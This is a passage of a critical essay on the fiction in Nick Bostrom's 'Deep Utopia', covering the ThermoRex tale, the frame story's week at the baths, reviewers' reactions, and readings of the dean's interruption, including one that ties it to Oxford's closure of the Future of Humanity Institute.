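A hedonist would probably refuse the request, because a long and happy life is at stake. Someone with a list of objective goods might refuse too, unless the list included making one's own decisions. A desire theorist has to choose between the one desire ThermoRex has now and the thousands it would have later. The superintelligent ThermoRex might well thank the trustees for overruling it, but that wouldn't prove them right, since they could have built a mind grateful for anything.

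The trustees might compromise by teaching the heater enough to make an informed choice. But each lesson would make it less like the heater that had asked to stay as it was, so they would already be partly overruling its request.

People with autopotency would face a similar choice about themselves, with the same person as both trustee and heater. For example, a woman who finds mathematics dull could alter her mind so that she loved it. She doesn't want to now, but if she made the change, she would be delighted and would find her old indifference sad. Neither attitude can settle whether she should change, because the choice determines which attitude she will have. Unlike ThermoRex, she has the advantage of an existing life, with friends and plans that the change could fit or damage. That advantage might shrink over several centuries of such changes.

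The question is harder when someone else makes the choice. A person in a solved world might want to remain an ordinary human while everyone around him became vastly more intelligent, and they might see his preference much as the trustees see the heater's. Davis thinks that people who lived to see such a world would want to change, and complains that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare in it. The tale of ThermoRex is a partial exception, since it is about what to do for a non-human mind when money and technology are no obstacle.

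#### Why readers preferred the heater

The Spectator Australia's reviewer called ThermoRex a "superb Voltairean conte", meaning a short philosophical tale like Voltaire's *Candide*. He or she thought it by far the most polished and entertaining digression in the book, and suggested publishing it separately as a small book for Christmas. It was Williams's favourite part. Another Goodreads reader, who thought the book bad in nearly every way, called the story its only redeeming feature but said Bostrom hadn't made the most of it.

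Alexander still found the ThermoRex story strange, but thought it "more obvious what Bostrom was trying to teach" than with the fox. One reason must be that a character asks the main question aloud at the end. The tale also has a single premise and comes late in the book. Going by Williams's page numbers, it begins more than 200 pages after the lecturer introduces deep redundancy, so readers already have the ideas they need when they meet the trustees. Readers of Feodor's story have to remember a plot that lectures on other subjects keep interrupting.

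Even so, not everyone got the point. Benzell thought the story was very good but a bit too long, and a reader called Adam apologised for not caring about the little heater.

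## Does the fiction help the philosophy?

Bostrom didn't set out to write a story, or even a book. He told Kirkus Reviews that *Deep Utopia* "kind of forced itself to be written" over about six years. He said in the same interview that the story put some distance between him and his ideas and let him attack them from several directions. Bostrom, who had tried stand-up comedy as a student in London, also hoped humour would make difficult material more approachable, but he insists that he "didn't dumb anything down".

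Reviewers mostly credit the lecturer's opinions to Bostrom, despite the fictional distance between them. That distance may still help readers, since it's easier to disagree with a pompous man whom students keep interrupting than with a famous Oxford professor. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom described this sort of humour to Max Raskin as the ability to see yourself from the point of view of someone "who is doing a caricature of you".

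### A fragment of utopia

Bostrom also told Kirkus Reviews that the three friends' week in the frame story could almost count as "a fragment of utopia". They spend their days at lectures, at a hot spring and at a party, which he sees as close to the life he would choose if nobody needed a job.

If he is right, the friends help support the lectures' argument. They already live in a small version of the leisure culture that the lecturer recommends. A reader who would gladly spend a week with them has some reason to think that life without a job could be good.

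Bostrom used a similar image earlier in *Letter from Utopia* (2008), a seven-page piece of fiction. Its narrator describes utopia as the hope that "scattered fragments of good" can one day be put together into a new kind of life. He asks his readers to remember the best moments of their lives, and one example he gives is a conversation on a terrace on a starry night, which is similar to an evening at the baths.

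The friends, however, don't live in a solved world. They show that people can enjoy their days without working, as pensioners also show, but that is only shallow redundancy. Deep redundancy would change their week a good deal. They have to attend the lectures to learn what the lecturer knows, whereas at technological maturity an AI could install the same knowledge in their brains while they slept. They are also lucky to live before the deadline Bostrom sees for philosophy. He told Bi that since his late teens he has expected AIs or enhanced humans to do philosophy much better after that point.

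The friends could keep the baths and one another's company, since a machine can't bathe for them. Conversation would be harder to keep. An argument over dinner about which of two rivers is longer ends when someone looks up the answer. In a solved world, the friends might be able to look up almost everything they argue about, including much of the philosophy, and could carry on only by agreeing not to. They might enjoy that, but they would be playing a game, which is the artificial purpose that many readers find unsatisfying.

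Bostrom's fragment of utopia also suits some people better than others, because it consists largely of people discussing philosophy. He told Bi that he finds it "a little bit funny" when philosophers conclude that the highest form of human life is being a philosopher, though he added that they might be right.

He described a future with wider appeal to Raskin. When he was a boy, he and his friends invented a new game almost every day, competed at it, and changed the rules when it got dull. "I think we might all be like children again," he said. An AI could help invent the games, unless inventing them was part of the fun, but people would still have to play them themselves, so three children playing with a ball would lose less to deep redundancy than three adults at a lecture.

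Even so, the frame story's week of talking and bathing may appeal strongly to someone who hates his job, whatever it leaves out about nanobots. In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, Bostrom told Steven Levy that giving up half of one's waking hours to work one doesn't enjoy or believe in is "like a partial form of slavery". When Levy suggested that a country like the United States wouldn't share its abundance with everyone, Bostrom conceded that Levy might be right, and said the book simply assumes that things go extremely well.

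### Do the parts belong together?

The Spectator Australia's reviewer admired every part of the book but didn't think the parts fit together. The reviewer counted four or perhaps five books in one volume, half of it a light read and half "granite-hard seminar fodder", and wanted Bostrom to put the jokes and the philosophy in separate books. Bostrom seems to have expected this criticism, since he apologises in the text for "the hodgepodge".

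Alexander gives the best defence of the form, which he thinks was a good decision, if a weird one. He says it is hard to get people through 468 pages of philosophy, and that the friends and the woodland animals gave him a pleasant break from it. Hammerton calls the form "a worthwhile but not wholly successful experiment". He mostly enjoyed the playfulness too, but he could see why a critic might want a book a third as long.

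Alexander's defence works only for readers who like the breaks. Clegg didn't find the fox's letters very restful. He called the book a "magnificent failure" and kept reading more for the satisfaction of finishing than for anything he learned. The defence also doesn't explain why Bostrom needed these particular stories, since a murder mystery could also have given readers a rest.

The satire can also leave readers unsure whether to concentrate harder or laugh when they reach a tedious page, and the page is boring to read even if the tedium is deliberate. The Spectator Australia's reviewer said the book contains both a demanding Oxford lecture and a parody of one, and the blogger Bayesian Investor wondered whether the more obscure passages were meant to make fun of aimless academic philosophy.

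### Stories set somewhere else

Alexander's main complaint is that Bostrom included several short stories but, as far as he could tell, set none of them in utopia. The lectures are largely about whether people in a solved world could have lives that we would find satisfying as stories, and an obvious way to find out is to write one. Alexander calls this a "Near Mode" test, meaning that we have to imagine something in concrete detail instead of in general terms. Saying what a particular woman in utopia does on a wet Tuesday, whom she argues with, and what she is looking forward to is harder than saying that utopia would have sport, communities and rituals. After finishing the book, Alexander wasn't sure he could write such a story himself.

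Another reader made a related complaint, that Bostrom classifies things in the lectures when he should bring them to life. On this view, utopia may be so unlike the present that our categories don't fit it, and the hard part is making it attractive at a gut level. The complaint seems only half right. Categories can show what is missing from a life, as the distinction between boredom and boringness does for Peer and his table legs. A vivid description of Peer's delight might have hidden the problem. But a classification won't make anyone want to move to utopia, and Hanson thought Bostrom hadn't overcome the usual difficulty of imagining a compelling one.

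Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that we wouldn't want to live in most of the utopias people have come up with, which tend to be cloying. Single improvements, such as eliminating childhood leukaemia, are easy to approve of. But as the improvements pile up, the result stops being attractive, much as a face does after too much plastic surgery. He suspects that this is because our goals belong to our present circumstances, so a life in which none of them applied would feel like somebody else's.

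If so, the dullness of a story about utopia might reflect its readers more than utopia itself. This warning is reasonable, but Bostrom can't rely on it too much, because anyone defending a dreadful utopia could say the same. His distinction between a good life and a good story is also limited. It explains why utopia might lack exciting plots, but Alexander asks only for lives that outsiders would recognise as happy and meaningful, and many novelists have portrayed such lives without including a war.

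#### The letter and the dragon

Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* comes closer to what Alexander wants. Its narrator is the reader's possible future self, who writes from utopia to ask for help in coming into existence. The letter-writer says that people must first learn to stop ageing and disease, expand their minds and raise their capacity for happiness. The writer Calum Chace cites the letter as proof that Bostrom can describe the benefits of technology rapturously, and is frustrated that *Deep Utopia* has so little of this.

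But the narrator tells us almost nothing about his day. He complains that his pen is as little use for describing his life as it would be against a charging war elephant. He says the reader's best moment is no closer to his life than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the sun. His most concrete remarks come near the end, in a list of short definitions. He defines tragedy in utopia as a snowman melting in the spring, and imperfection as how utopians honour the traditions and wishes of the past. The definition of imperfection is an early version of the fifth ring in the lecturer's defence.

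So the letter is set in utopia but has no story. The narrator may be the least redundant person there, because he has one project, persuading the reader, and he can't complete it without help from someone living before utopia.

"The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", published in 2005, is much simpler. A dragon eats thousands of people every day, and wise men explain why this is natural and even good for them, until engineers build a missile and kill it. The dragon stands for ageing, and Bostrom adds a moral at the end to make the meaning clear. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of the Oxford institute that Bostrom founded and directed, Anders Sandberg (2024) notes that the fable inspired songs, artworks and several animated cartoons. An animator would probably have to decide what Feodor's letters mean before adapting them.

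Bostrom had already made up his mind about ageing when he wrote the fable, whereas *Deep Utopia* is about questions he hadn't settled. That could justify less tidy fiction, but it doesn't justify obscurity, because the story of ThermoRex has a premise that is easy to repeat and still ends with a difficult question. Bostrom could have written the fox's story as clearly and left its question open.

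### Plato, Sophie and the dean

Reviewers have compared the book to philosophical and scientific dialogues. Davis calls it partly a Platonic dialogue. The Spectator Australia's reviewer says the sage in a Socratic dialogue typically treats the other speakers harshly, and finds Bostrom unusually generous to his students. Clegg was reminded of Galileo's *Two New Sciences*, in which three men talk over several days, and to a lesser extent of David Foster Wallace's long novel *Infinite Jest*.

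At one point, the friends discuss whether they are characters in a book, which reminded Chace of *Sophie's World*, Jostein Gaarder's 1991 novel about the history of philosophy. Gaarder's heroine learns that she is fictional around the time she studies George Berkeley, who thought that things exist only in minds, so the twist makes the lesson vivid. Bostrom, who is well known for arguing that we might be living in a computer simulation, had a similar opportunity. A character who suspects she is fictional is in much the same position as a person who suspects he is simulated. Reviewers don't report whether the friends take the idea any further.

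Plato also offers a precedent for the missing answer on Saturday. In the *Euthyphro*, Socrates keeps asking what piety is until Euthyphro says he is in a hurry and leaves. But by then Socrates has refuted each of Euthyphro's definitions, so readers at least know which answers fail. Bostrom's readers have to work out more of this for themselves. Hammerton finds it "jarring" that the book has no conclusion explaining the point of the preceding discussion.

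#### Why does the dean stop the lecture?

The dean's interruption may just be a joke. Double bookings of the hall and a fire alarm have interrupted the lectures before, so the audience should be used to it. The lecturer has also already made fun of the question by comparing it to asking for a recommended shoe size, then adding that the best size is ten. Chace hears an echo of Douglas Adams's *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer spends millions of years on the ultimate question and answers 42. The joke also fits the lecturer's own theory, because if meaning depends on the individual, a single answer would be wrong for most people in the packed hall.

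Bostrom may also have wanted to avoid giving a verdict. Chace says the dean spares him from having to give one. The Spectator Australia quotes a passage in which Bostrom describes his views as "complicated and uncertain and pluralistic-leaning, and not yet properly developed".

Bostrom has a better reason for leaving the matter open. He told Clearer Thinking that the book's "secret purpose" is to prepare people to choose a future, and he worries that they will fall back on a stock idea or that their answer will depend on their brain chemistry that day. If the lecturer had announced the meaning of life, he would have given them another stock idea.

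This is a good reply to anyone who wanted the answer, but Hammerton asked for less. He wanted Bostrom to return to the reasons he gave at the start for caring about deep utopia and say what the discussion had added. Physicists can report what their particle accelerator produced without having a theory of everything, and Bostrom could likewise have reported which values seemed to survive in a solved world and which didn't. As Bostrom pointed out to Levy, meaning is only one of the values the book considers, so the dean didn't have to prevent a summary of the others.

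#### Oxford and the sponsors

The dean may also be a comment on Oxford. The university closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024, and a week later Bayesian Investor suggested that the ending referred to this, but found the message too cryptic to decipher. Bostrom can't have been reacting to the closure itself, because the book had come out 20 days earlier.

He could have been thinking of the years before it. Sandberg, who worked at the institute, says the philosophy faculty barred it from hiring or raising funds starting in 2020, and announced in late 2023 that the remaining contracts wouldn't be renewed. Bostrom was writing the book for much of that time. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and a lecturer whose audience keeps growing until a dean cancels him would be a fair caricature of that. Sandberg admits that he is biased, and that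 the institute neglected university politics and made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of Oxford.

Alexander found another hint that Bostrom was making private jokes about the university in the odd name of a character at the lectures, "Nospmit". He takes it to be a reference to an Oxford philosopher, though he couldn't see why that philosopher should be there. When Kirkus Reviews' interviewer said the jokes about bureaucracy would make academics laugh, Bostrom replied that they might find them "depressingly familiar". But he also hopes people will read the book as a love letter to academia.

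The hall's sponsors work as satire without any hidden meaning. The university sells the name to whoever will pay, however bad the buyer's reputation. If Davis is right that the last sponsor is FTX, the satire also targets Bostrom's own friends. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the exchange, was a leading donor to effective altruism, the movement whose success helped make Bostrom famous. FTX collapsed in November 2022, which would suggest that Bostrom was still revising the Saturday lecture more than two years after the freeze began.

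According to Sandberg, the real Oxford was much less eager for money. One of the institute's administrators invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which was how many it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

The Oxford reading is plausible, but the joke works without it. Bostrom may well have started with a running gag about double bookings and found that it suited both his doubts and his situation. He hasn't said much to clarify this. He and Raskin discussed the institute, his diet and his stand-up comedy, but not the dean.
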